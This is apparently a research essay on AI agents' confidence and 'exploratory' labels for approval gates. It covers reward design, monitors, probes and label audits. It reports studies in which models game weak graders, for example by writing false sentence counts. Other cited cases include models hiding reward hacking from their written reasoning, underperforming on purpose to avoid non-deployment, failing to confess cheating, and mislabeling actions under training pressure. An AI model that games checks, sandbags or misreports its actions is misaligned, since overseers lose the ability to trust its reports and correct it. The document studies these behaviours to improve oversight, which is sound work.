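However, one default setting undermines this. OpenHands warns that "unknown" doesn't mean safe, and it asks the user when every check returns "unknown". But if any check returns a definite rating, OpenHands ignores the unknown ones, so an agent's "unknown" label has no effect when a fixed rule rates the command low-risk. A stricter setting asks the user whenever any check returns "unknown", as a one-way label requires.

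AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings* recommends showing reviewers the agent's confidence and explaining what the score means, so that they don't trust high scores too much. AWS considers low confidence a useful warning when a person is judging whether an agent's recommendation is correct. But it considers the agent's confidence less useful when a person is deciding whether to allow a high-risk action, because the agent wouldn't have proposed the action if it thought the action was wrong. For these decisions, AWS recommends independent signals instead, such as policy checks and warnings about unusual behavior.

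AWS's reason is a little too strong. An agent may propose a last-minute repair that it expects to fail, or an exploratory action to test a guess that it expects to be false. Knowing about that doubt would help a person decide whether to allow the action. Knowing that an agent is confident would help much less, because most agents that propose a restart presumably expect it to work.

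## How training and incentives change the labels

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a grader gives each attempt at a task a reward and training makes the behavior that earned more reward more common. If labels affect the reward, training also changes how the agent labels its actions. This is one form of optimization pressure, which is any training, selection or incentive that changes what an agent says because some statements are rewarded more than others. Optimization pressure can make labels less truthful, but a well-designed reward can make them more truthful.

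### A reward for honest forecasts

The Brier score can serve as such a reward. It is lower for better forecasts, so we subtract it from 1, with q for the stated confidence and y for the outcome (1 if the action is right, 0 if it is wrong):

reward = 1 − (q − y)²

If the agent believes that the action has a chance p of being right, it expects to lose (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p:

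expected reward = 1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²
= 1 − p + 2pq − q²
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on what the agent states. It lowers the expected reward unless the stated probability q equals the agent's belief p, so the agent does best by stating its belief. If its belief is 60%, its expected reward is 0.76 for stating 60% and 0.72 for stating 80%.

Now suppose that the reward also rises by k times the stated confidence, perhaps because the people who grade the agent like to hear that it is sure. The expected reward becomes 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² + kq. Its slope is −2(q − p) + k, which is zero when

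q = p + k/2

If k is 0.4, an agent that believes 60% should say 80%. It then expects 1.04, compared with 1.00 for the truth.

This exaggeration is the same for every belief, so an engineer who knew k could subtract 20 points from each forecast. But forecasts can't go above 100%, so the agent would say 100% for every action it believes has at least an 80% chance of working. The engineer then couldn't tell a restart with an 80% chance from one with a 99% chance.

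When training an agent on simulated household tasks, Hathidara added an extra reward of 0.1 × 4q(1 − q), where q is the agent's reported confidence. This reward is highest at 50% and was meant to stop confidence from collapsing to 0 or 100%. With it, the best report is (p + 0.2) / 1.4, where p is the probability the agent believes. An agent should report 79% when it believes 90%, and 18% when it believes 5.7%, the share of steps that belonged to successful runs. The two versions of the agent trained with this reward ended with calibration errors of about 0.115, compared with about 0.054 for two others that earned a bonus for differing from the average confidence in their group of attempts. Each version had only one training run, but the difference is in the direction the formula predicts.

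### What each word earns

The same reasoning works for two labels. Suppose an agent that labels an action "confident" earns 1 point if the action is right and loses 4 if it is wrong, while an agent that labels it "exploratory" earns 0 either way. If the action has probability p of being right, the expected reward for "confident" is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is above zero when p is above 0.8. The agent therefore does best to use "confident" only when it is more than 80% sure, and the developer can move this threshold by changing the penalty.

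Suppose next that each exploratory label carries a penalty of 1 because it interrupts someone. "Confident" is now the better choice when 5p − 4 is above −1, or p is above 0.6. The agent therefore switches its label from exploratory to confident for actions with p between 0.6 and 0.8, though its beliefs about them haven't changed.

Forgiving exploratory failures has the opposite effect. A grader might reward right actions under either label but ignore failures labeled exploratory, because experiments are allowed to fail. "Exploratory" then earns p on average, while "confident" earns 5p − 4, which is lower unless success is certain. The agent should therefore call everything exploratory. Even if the grader gave only half credit for exploratory successes, the threshold for "confident" would rise from 80% to 89%.

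| Chance of being right | "Confident" | "Exploratory" earns 0 | "Exploratory" costs 1 | "Exploratory" failures forgiven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.5 | 0 | −1 | +0.3 |
| 70% | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | +0.7 |
| 90% | +0.5 | 0 | −1 | +0.9 |

Forgiving failures labeled exploratory can also change what the agent does. A restart with a 30% chance of working is worth no more than doing nothing, under either label, if failures aren't forgiven. With forgiveness, the agent earns an average reward of 0.3 by restarting the service and labeling the action exploratory, even if failed restarts charge customers twice.

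A developer who penalized every failed probe would teach the agent not to investigate. It would be better to judge an exploratory action by whether it returned the information the agent was looking for, and to penalize the same harm equally under either label. A failed search for a log would then carry no penalty, and charging a customer twice would carry the same penalty in an experiment as in a repair.

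If an approval gate holds exploratory actions and the agent gets more reward for finishing sooner, labeling an action "exploratory" delays the agent and lowers its reward. Even under a one-way gate, training can then teach the agent to stop reporting doubt, in which case the label adds nothing.

### When models learn to bluff

These thresholds assume an agent that always picks the label with the highest reward. Training doesn't always produce such an agent, as Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found in *Honesty Is a Race* when they trained small language models on a similar choice that didn't involve labeling actions. In one version, the models judged whether a Python function was correct or buggy. A model that answered "buggy" had to give an input on which the function failed, and a program checked that input, but nothing checked the answer "correct".

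One function was supposed to compute a term of an arithmetic progression, but a wrong constant made it return 7 for an input where the right value was 9. A model earned a reward r for finding this input, or b for saying "correct", which didn't require finding anything.

The honest answer to a buggy function earns r if the model's counterexample works. If that happens with probability p, honesty earns pr on average, while the bluff earns b. Training should therefore preserve honesty if pr is greater than b. Before this training, one of the models found a working counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b.

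Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven setups, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest answer in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing paid. No run with pr/b above 1 ended that way. Far enough below 1, runs did collapse in six of the seven setups. (In the seventh, no run below 1 had collapsed.)

In the mathematics setup, the unchecked answer was "I don't know". The model could solve about 70% of the problems it attempted, but it learned to stop attempting them when the reward for "I don't know" was high enough. This is similar to an agent labeling every action exploratory to avoid blame.

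Training can change labels much more than the two-label example suggests. In that example, a penalty of 1 changes the label only on actions with a 60% to 80% chance of success. In these experiments, honest answers sometimes almost disappeared, because reinforcing a bluff on one problem also makes bluffing more likely on others.

Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model had time to improve. On one set of logic puzzles with pr/b at 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85% because practice made the model's honest answers succeed more often. Four comparison runs rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. Improving did not increase the reward in these runs, and honesty collapsed in all four. An agent's labels could similarly depend on whether someone checks them, even if the average reward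 is the same.

Rewarding honest admissions of doubt much more heavily is not a solution, because models are then likely to report doubt about good work too. When pr/b was 3, two models called only 45% and 52% of correct functions correct and the rest buggy.

After the model's honesty had collapsed on the simpler logic puzzles, a simple classifier built before the training could still identify the right answer from the model's internal activity. The model had apparently kept the information and changed only what it said.

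### Where the pressure comes from

Many graders reward guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 25% chance of being right averages 0.25 points, more than admitting ignorance. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) cites the company's research on hallucinations, by Kalai and colleagues, as showing that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty. A coding test that counts only finished repairs also rewards guessing, because an agent scores 0 if it stops when it isn't sure which address is current.

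Preference training is another likely source. People compare two responses, and training makes the model's responses more like the ones they preferred. If people tend to choose the surer-sounding of two otherwise equally good responses, their choice works like the side payment k. The experiment in which "I am sure" made people more confident in an answer didn't train a model on their choices, but it suggests they would reward that wording.

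Customers can have the same influence without any training. Two agents could do the same work, with chances of being right spread evenly between 50% and 100%, but use different thresholds for their labels. One calls an action confident above 80% and the other above 60%, and a gate holds the exploratory actions for an engineer. The first agent interrupts the engineer on 60% of its actions and the second on only 20%, but 20% of the second agent's confident actions are wrong, compared with 10% of the first's. An engineer trying out both agents would notice the difference in interruptions within an hour, but would need a record of labels and outcomes to notice the difference in errors. If customers then choose the agent that interrupts less, other developers have a reason to copy it.

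Text that an agent reads while it works can also influence what it declares.

Several training pressures can act on an agent at once, so a developer who finds that it overuses "confident" may not know which reward to change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common. Developers could apply it to an agent's tendency to label doubtful actions "confident."

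### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence together

A developer wants an agent that is right as well as one that is honest about its chances. Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reward both at once. As Xuan and colleagues describe their work, rewarding only right answers can worsen calibration by encouraging guesses, so Damani and colleagues subtracted a Brier term:

reward = y − λ(q − y)²

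Here y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets the weight of the confidence term. In the original design, λ is 1.

This reward encourages honest confidence reports for any positive λ, but setting λ to 1 weakens the incentive to work on hard questions. At 0% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong answer also earns 0, so the lowest reward for a right answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right earns p² on average. If it works harder on a hard question and raises that chance from 0 to 10%, it gains only 0.01, compared with 0.10 if the reward counted only right answers. It therefore loses little by giving up and reporting 0% confidence.

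Xuan and colleagues tried to fix this with a second formula:

reward for a right answer = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
reward for a wrong answer = −β₂q²

Both weights are positive, so a right answer scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever confidence the model states. If both weights equal β, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right has an expected score of p + βp². When β is 1, raising that chance from 0 to 10% raises the expected score by 0.11.

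The best report under this formula is β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)), which matches the model's actual belief, p, only if the weights β₁ and β₂ are equal. If β₂ were twice β₁, a model that believed 60% would score best by reporting 43%. When the weights are equal, the second formula is a rescaled version of the first, with λ equal to β / (1 + β). Any λ below 1 removes the overlap.

Xuan and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions with a search engine and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the smallest model's results on NQ, one of the two question sets used in training.

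| What the reward included | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| First formula, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| First formula, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Second formula | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

With λ at 1, the model's confidence became very accurate, but it answered only about half as many questions correctly. The figures match what we would see if the model only ever gave 0% or 100% confidence, and gave 0% on about two-thirds of the questions, nearly all of which it got wrong. An agent trained this way could get very good at predicting which of its repairs will fail because it fails more often. Under the same reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 65.2% on NQ but fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on a separate set of unfamiliar questions.

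The second formula avoided most of this loss. It reduced calibration error most for the smallest model on the unfamiliar questions, by 68%, from 0.610 to 0.192. Accuracy there rose slightly, from 34.8% to 36.6%. AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.763, so the model had become somewhat better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just stating lower confidence.

The NQ results with the second formula also fit a model that outputs only 0% or 100% confidence. Such a model would have given 100% to about half of its answers, and been right on about 65% of those and about a quarter of the rest.

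The improvement was smaller on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, a harder setting in which the model could run Python. Calibration error fell only from 0.692 to 0.573. In both settings, the reward scored only the final answer, so the model's confidence in a single search or piece of code didn't affect it.

### Training over a long task

Hathidara's agent, by contrast, got a reward at every step based on how well its stated confidence predicted whether the run would succeed. The agent attempted each task six times. If all six attempts failed, the agent got a higher reward at every step for stating low confidence, and it learned that it usually fails at tasks of this kind. It could learn to recognize an attempt that was going badly only from tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

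This may explain why the trained agent mostly got better at recognizing hard tasks. Before training, when it produced its most likely output, it forecast a 50% chance of success at the first step of all 64 sample tasks. Afterward, its first forecast distinguished successful from failed runs to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. The added reward didn't make the agent worse at the tasks. It finished 19% to 20% of them, compared with 20% before.

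In separate training on recorded runs from the simulated shop, the form of the confidence reward made little difference to how well the agent ranked its steps. Six forms led to AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, while a reward without a confidence term reached only 0.56. One of the six penalized the plain distance between confidence and outcome, so the agent did best by reporting 100% when success was more likely than failure and 0% when it was less likely. AUROC doesn't detect this exaggeration, so a developer who wants accurate probabilities has a reason to prefer the Brier score.

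These experiments show that small models can learn to make informative forecasts during long tasks without losing ability. But if a developer used the outcome of the whole task to train the label on the configuration edit, the agent would learn to label good edits exploratory whenever the task looked hard. An overseer would then misread the label as doubt about the edit.

The "exploratory" label is even harder to train this way, because a grader would have to judge the agent's purpose, and the agent could learn to satisfy the grader without becoming more truthful.

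### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning about its behavior. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

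If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the solutions suggest, the number the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Someone who had read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models.

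An agent could learn to mislabel its actions if training penalizes the label instead of the action. Suppose a developer wants fewer tentative restarts on live systems and subtracts reward whenever the agent restarts a service under the label "exploratory". The agent can avoid the penalty by not restarting, or by restarting and writing "confident". Changing the label is probably easier to learn because the agent can keep making the same repair.

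However, a model can't omit a required label the way it can omit a shortcut from its reasoning, so pressure on the label would produce a false statement, which someone could later compare with the outcome. Also, penalizing a mention of a shortcut punishes the model for being truthful, whereas a Brier reward penalizes a forecast only for being far from what happened. So Google's result is a reason not to penalize admissions, but not a reason to avoid rewarding accurate ones.

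### Rewarding admissions separately

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that the agent knew it was cheating in 454 of 467 cheating episodes (97%), but what agents then told the user varied widely from model to model. Whether an agent reports deliberate cheating, then, depends more on its incentive to report than on its knowledge.

OpenAI tried to change that incentive with what it calls confessions. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had given its answer, OpenAI prompted it to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it had followed each one, and mention anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scored this report only for honesty. The score didn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that had cheated could keep that reward and earn another for admitting it.

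In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Taken literally, that is a percentage of all cases, not just those with violations. If the model had broken its instructions in 22% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess a fifth of those violations.

OpenAI also trained a model with a grader that was easy to fool. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The same weak grader scored the model's confessions, but they still became more honest during training. By the end, the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

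Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* by comparing probabilities. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, tricking the grader has the higher expected reward. But if a false confession also has a 50% chance of getting past the grader, a true confession has the higher expected reward when the grader can verify it more than half the time. A model that cheated on a test can usually show how it did so, which is much easier than solving the problem.

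The argument is weaker when a model reports no violations. To verify that report, the grader has to check the whole answer, which may be as hard as the original grading. A model that can predict which violations the grader will miss could learn to report only the ones the grader would catch.

In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training made the model more likely to admit bad behavior clearly. It changed little when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model rarely accused itself falsely. The exception was a test in which the model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the apparent failures there, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit. It therefore left out its purpose, which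 an "exploratory" label is supposed to provide.

OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. A separate reward for honesty can't make a model admit a mistake it doesn't know about. In Barak and colleagues' tests, monitors sometimes detected more when they were given the confession instead of the written reasoning, or in addition to it. But monitors with confessions often did worse than monitors with the reasoning. A confession covers only the questions on the form.

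Other researchers have separated the reporter further from the agent. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) added a second role, the observer, to the model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same network as the assistant, answers questions about it in the third person, and is trained only for accuracy. On held-out tests for behavior such as flattery, lying and cheating, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907. Giving the assistant itself the same training produced 0.877, more general honesty training produced 0.864, and asking the untrained assistant produced 0.776.

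One of the tests is close to the proposal. The observer had to judge whether a tool action the assistant proposed in a coding task was a legitimate step or an attempt to cheat. The test had only 40 cases and didn't cover whether the action was exploratory, but the observer can answer before an action runs, as an approval gate requires.

Two larger models trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing a network with the assistant gives the observer information that an outside model lacks. But training the observer can also change the assistant, so the researchers added training that kept the assistant close to its original behavior. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids the problem by putting the honest reporter in a small network add-on that stays off while the main model works.

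A developer could reward action labels in the same way, with one score for the repair and another for the accuracy of the label. But unlike a confession, which comes too late to affect the work, a label can make a gate hold the restart. If the repair then takes longer or an engineer stops it, the agent may lose task reward for labeling the action honestly, even with separate scores. To prevent this, the developer could train the agent on runs in which no gate reads the labels, or leave waiting time and refused approvals out of the task reward. Neither change would stop customers from preferring an agent that interrupts them less.

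## Checking labels against other evidence

An agent that misreads a log will probably make the wrong edit and label it confident, because the edit and the label come from the same misreading. Training can also change the label without changing the action. A second source of evidence is therefore most useful if it goes wrong for different reasons than the agent.

In the 200-action example, 30 of the 150 actions labeled confident were wrong. Suppose a monitor flags 70% of wrong actions and 10% of right ones, regardless of what the agent believes. It flags 21 of the 30 errors and 12 of the 120 right actions, so the engineer finds most of the errors by reading 33 actions instead of 150. If the monitor makes the same mistakes as the agent and flags only 20% of these errors, the engineer reads 18 actions and finds only 6 of the errors.

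| Second source | What it reads | What it outputs | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory calibrator | Token probabilities from the whole run | The chance that the run succeeded | Access to those probabilities and a few hundred scored runs |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activity | The chance of success, or the need for a tool and its risk | Access to the model itself and labeled examples |
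| Second model | The context and the proposed action | The chance that the action is right | Another model call for each action |
| Repeated runs | Other attempts at the same task | How far the attempts agree | Several runs, in a copy if the tools change anything |
| Later judge | The action and what followed | A label or a verdict | Another model, and people to check it |

### Token probabilities and internal activity

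A language model gives each token a probability as it writes, and these probabilities may show uncertainty that the model's stated confidence leaves out. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, summarize the probabilities from a whole run in 48 numbers. Some measure how much the probabilities vary within a step, and others measure how they change between steps or their values at the start and end. A logistic regression, which weights and adds these numbers, then estimates the chance that the run succeeded.

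They compared this calibrator with the agent's stated confidence and with four simpler methods that average the token probabilities. The table shows the best of those four for each measure.

| Questions | Calibration error: stated | Averaged tokens | Calibrator | AUROC: stated | Averaged tokens | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.752 |
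| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.454 | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.649 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.433 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

On HLE, the calibration error fell almost to zero, but the AUROC rose by only 0.03. The calibrator seems to have learned mainly how rarely the agent succeeds on such questions. The gains on the other two sets are more useful because the calibrator also got better at telling successful runs from failed ones.

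The calculation takes almost no time, but many providers hide token probabilities. A calibrator may also need new data for each kind of work. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on multiple-choice questions and applied it to HLE, its calibration error was 0.504. Its AUROC matched that of a calibrator trained on HLE, meaning it ranked the runs equally well, so rescaling might have fixed the calibration error. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA ranked GPQA runs worse, with an AUROC of 0.629 instead of 0.706.

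The calibrator scores a run after it finishes, when the restart in the payment job has already charged the cards. It could help the engineer choose which of last night's runs to inspect, but not decide whether to allow the restart.

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested two kinds of probe on three open models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, which solved tasks in a Bash shell, an SQL database and Python. One kind measures how the model's internal state shifts during the run, and the other averages the states at the end of each action across the run.

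In all nine combinations of model and environment, the better of the two methods had a higher AUROC than Zhang and colleagues' calibrator, by 0.03 to 0.14. Its AUROC was also 0.14 to 0.33 higher than that of a rescaled average of token probabilities. Picking the better method after seeing the results slightly favors the two methods, since the action-based one had a lower AUROC than the calibrator in one combination, DeepSeek's model in the Bash shell. Mammen and colleagues did not compare either method with stated confidence.

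One check is estimated to take less than 0.05 milliseconds, because it reads activity the model has already computed. But only someone who runs the model can read that activity. Both methods forecast whether the whole task will succeed, so a low score just before the restart could mean that the task is hard rather than that the restart is wrong.

### Probes for missing calls and risky ones

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to predict two narrower things just before each action: whether the agent needs a tool, and whether the next call is low, medium or high risk. They did not compare the probes with stated confidence or token probabilities.

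The first question covers omitted tool calls, which no action label can reveal. An agent that restarts the payment service without querying the database has no query to label. In a replay of recorded tasks, the model GPT-OSS 20B left out a call on 34% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions. On a separate test set, however, the probe raised false alarms on 23% of the steps that needed no tool.

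The probes use features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the raw activity so that people can inspect them. Using these features instead of the raw activity lowers accuracy at predicting tool need from 82% to 75% for GPT-OSS and from 81% to 71% for Gemma 3 27B. The features still may not explain much, since the strongest one for Gemma is labeled "punctuation, numbers, list sequences".

Most tool calls were low risk, so answering "low" every time would have been right on 89% of GPT-OSS's calls and 87% of Gemma's. The risk probes did slightly better, at 90% and 89%. They identified 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma. On another benchmark, risk ratings matched the expected tier only 44% to 53% of the time, even with probes on the raw activity.

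Those tiers come from keywords in the tools' names, and general shell tools count as high risk. If an agent used a shell both to read the log and to restart the service, both actions would be labeled high risk, so even a perfect probe of this kind couldn't tell them apart.

### A second model's opinion

A harness can also show another model what the agent saw and the call it proposes. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, do this with an open model whose token probabilities they can read. One of their scores is the probability that this model answers "yes" when asked whether the call is correct. Another measures how strongly the user's request supports a value in the call, such as the address in the configuration edit:

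score = log P(value | context and request) − log P(value | context without the request)

The subtraction keeps a common default value from scoring well just because it is common.

The advantage over stated confidence varies a lot. On 139 solutions to hard programming problems, where a large model did the scoring, the "yes" score had an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. With a smaller scorer, the average advantage across five other datasets was only 0.022. On tool calls by three other agents, the score for argument values beat stated confidence by 0.07 to 0.28.

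Some of the advantage comes from reading a model's probabilities instead of asking it for a number. Zhao and colleagues took both from the same model. On five of six datasets, the probability of "yes" had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.18 higher than the number the model stated on a scale from 0 to 100.

A check takes 123 to 159 milliseconds, short enough for an approval gate. But it works only if the context has enough information to tell whether the call is right. If the configuration lists two addresses and nothing indicates which is current, the second model has to guess too. Without the subtraction, a wrong value can even get a higher probability than the right one if the wrong value is the usual one. Anyone who uses that simpler score therefore needs scored examples to find out whether a high probability means the call is right or wrong.

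*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a second model, the critic, to learn from experience without retraining. Before each action, the critic estimates the chance that the action will advance the task. After the run, another model labels each action productive or unproductive, and the system stores that label with the critic's original estimate. When a similar action comes up, the critic sees the closest productive and unproductive examples.

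With GPT-5.4 as the critic, these records cut calibration error on shell tasks from 0.338 to 0.254 and raised AUROC from 0.590 to 0.635, compared with the critic's plain stated confidence. The gains were much larger on recorded web tasks, where calibration error fell from 0.500 to 0.176 and AUROC rose from 0.502 to 0.704. The system scores each action early enough for a gate to stop it. But if the labeling model labels a sensible search that found nothing as unproductive, the critic will learn to underrate legitimate exploration.

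### Running the agent again

An agent that takes different routes or reaches different answers on the same task may be unsure, even if it labels its actions confident. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 factual questions. He also measured the stated confidence of three of the models on half of the questions. For these models, disagreement between five runs detected failures with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence. Adding stated confidence to the disagreement score didn't improve detection.

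Keeping only the questions on which three runs agreed raised those models' accuracy from 74–82% for single runs to 87–88%. This excluded about 40% of the questions and tripled the cost. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained only about one percentage point.

Agreement between repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. In 5.5% to 10% of cases, a model followed nearly the same route in every run and was usually wrong. Such cases made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors. The problem is worse for agents that hardly vary. When Zhao and colleagues had two closed models produce each call five times, 94% to 96% of the calls were identical, and disagreement had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. Comparing two different models avoids this problem. In their tests, disagreement between two scorers from different developers had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80.

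Disagreement is also hard to trace to a single action. In Mehta's experiment, agreement at the second step predicted success little better than chance. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, examined 1,140 runs and found that agents were right 90% of the time on tasks where they used tools in a consistent sequence, compared with 61% where the sequence was inconsistent. Differences in the tools' arguments had no significant link to success. That result is an average, so such differences could still matter in the payment job, where the address is an argument.

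Mehta's agents only searched and read fixed documents, so their runs couldn't affect each other. But three runs of the payment job on the real system could charge customers three times. The engineer would need a copy of the system with fake cards, which makes this method too slow for most approvals.

Sometimes disagreement shows that the task is unclear. Lin (2026), in *Why Your Agent Disagrees With Itself (And What To Do About It)*, describes an agent that judged 93 security alerts three times each and changed its verdict on about a quarter. In such cases, the customer may never have said whether blocked login attempts count as a threat. Neither verdict is then a mistake, and a person has to set a policy.

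### Labels assigned afterwards

Another model can read the record of a run and label each action. This costs far less than paying people, but someone has to check that the model's labels match theirs. Plain agreement can look better than it is. If two annotators each call 75% of actions exploratory at random, they agree on 62.5% of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

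If the two agree on 90% of these actions, kappa is (0.9 − 0.625) / 0.375, or 0.73. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Study | What the judges assessed | Kappa between people and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behavior | The kind of behavior in each step, such as retrieval or planning | 0.11 to 0.43 |
| Phone tasks | Agents' work, step by step | 0.51 to 0.61 |
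| Deception in a simulation | 23 listed behaviors | 0.71 |
| Goals, plans and actions | Named criteria for the whole run | 0.64 to 0.86 |

The first row, from *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), is closest to judging whether an action was exploratory, and it has the lowest agreement. It compares one person with one model on 56 steps, so the low agreement may be due to poor judgments by the model or to vague categories. *iOSWorld* (2026), the second row's source, attributes the lower agreement of its step-by-step judge mainly to leniency. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), which used the list of 23 behaviors, agreement between two people was 0.79, only slightly higher than their agreement with the model. The last row is from *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025).

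Precise criteria give better results. An auditor could ask the judge whether the agent had already seen the rows and whether its next step depended on them, rather than whether the query was exploratory.

People also disagree about whether an agent succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.77. Checking a judge against human verdicts can't show that it is more accurate than those verdicts.

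### An audit of 400 actions

The company could audit the labels as follows:

1. Draw actions at random from those labeled confident and those labeled exploratory, and take at most one action from each run.
2. Remove the label and any text that gives it away. Keep the command, what the agent had seen before it, and what happened afterwards.
3. Have two people score each action by a rule written in advance. What counts as right depends on the action's purpose, so they first have to work that out from the record.
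4. Restore the labels and publish the error rates for each label and each type of action, with the number of actions behind each rate.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) used similar blinding to check a model judge. Three experts scored 100 runs using the same information as the judge, but without seeing its verdicts.

If a sample of n actions has an error rate of p, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

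If 20 of 400 confident actions are errors, the error rate is 5% with a margin of 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between about 3% and 7%. If 400 exploratory actions have an error rate of 10%, the difference of 5 points is larger than its margin of 3.6 points, which is enough to show that error rates differ between the two labels.

The margin is valid only if the actions are independent. If the auditors sampled ten actions from each of 40 runs, and errors within a run had a correlation of 0.1, the margin would grow to 2.9 points.

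Results for each type of action matter because a label can look good only because it is used more often on easier work. For example, exploratory actions could do worse than confident ones among both reads and changes, but better overall.

| Label | Errors in reads | Errors in changes | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory (90% reads) | 4% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Confident (20% reads) | 2% | 10% | 8.4% |

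A random sample may include very few calls of the most dangerous type. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates, a sample of 400 would include about three. The auditors should sample irreversible calls separately, then weight each type by its real share of calls when they calculate the overall rate. They should also separate early steps from late ones, because *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found that pooling them can hide overconfidence that appears only late in a run.

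Scoring mistakes can matter more than the sampling margin of error. Suppose the true error rate is 5%, and the scorers miss 10% of errors and wrongly fault 3% of right actions. They would report an error rate of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 7.4%, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the difference. Zhang and colleagues' model judge disagreed with experts in 5% to 10% of cases, which is at least as often as the actions in this example go wrong. If a model does the scoring, people should rescore a random part of the sample to estimate both kinds of mistake.

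Monitors are better suited to a separate search for errors. Zhao and colleagues planted one wrong call in each run and allowed one check per run. Checking the call with the lowest score fixed the error in 92% of runs on one dataset, while checking a random call fixed it in 42%. But a sample of suspicious actions would overstate the error rate, so the published figures should use only the random sample.

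The company should repeat the audit when the model changes or a gate starts acting on the labels. If the gate stops some actions, the auditors have to try the stopped actions in a copy of the system. Otherwise, the sample will contain only the ones someone approved.

### Whether the label is still needed

If a monitor predicts errors better than the agent does, the company could drop the labels and use the monitor. Mehta's result supports this, since adding stated confidence to disagreement between runs did not improve error prediction. Where a good monitor is available, this objection to labels is largely right about forecasting whether an action will work. A customer who uses the agent only through a provider's interface usually can't read its activations, but can still pay for a second model to monitor it.

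The engineer can't tell from a score of 0.31 for the package installation whether the agent's purpose was to learn the old version or to repair the job. A later judge can infer a purpose, but agreement on such questions is low, and the inference is the judge's belief rather than the agent's.

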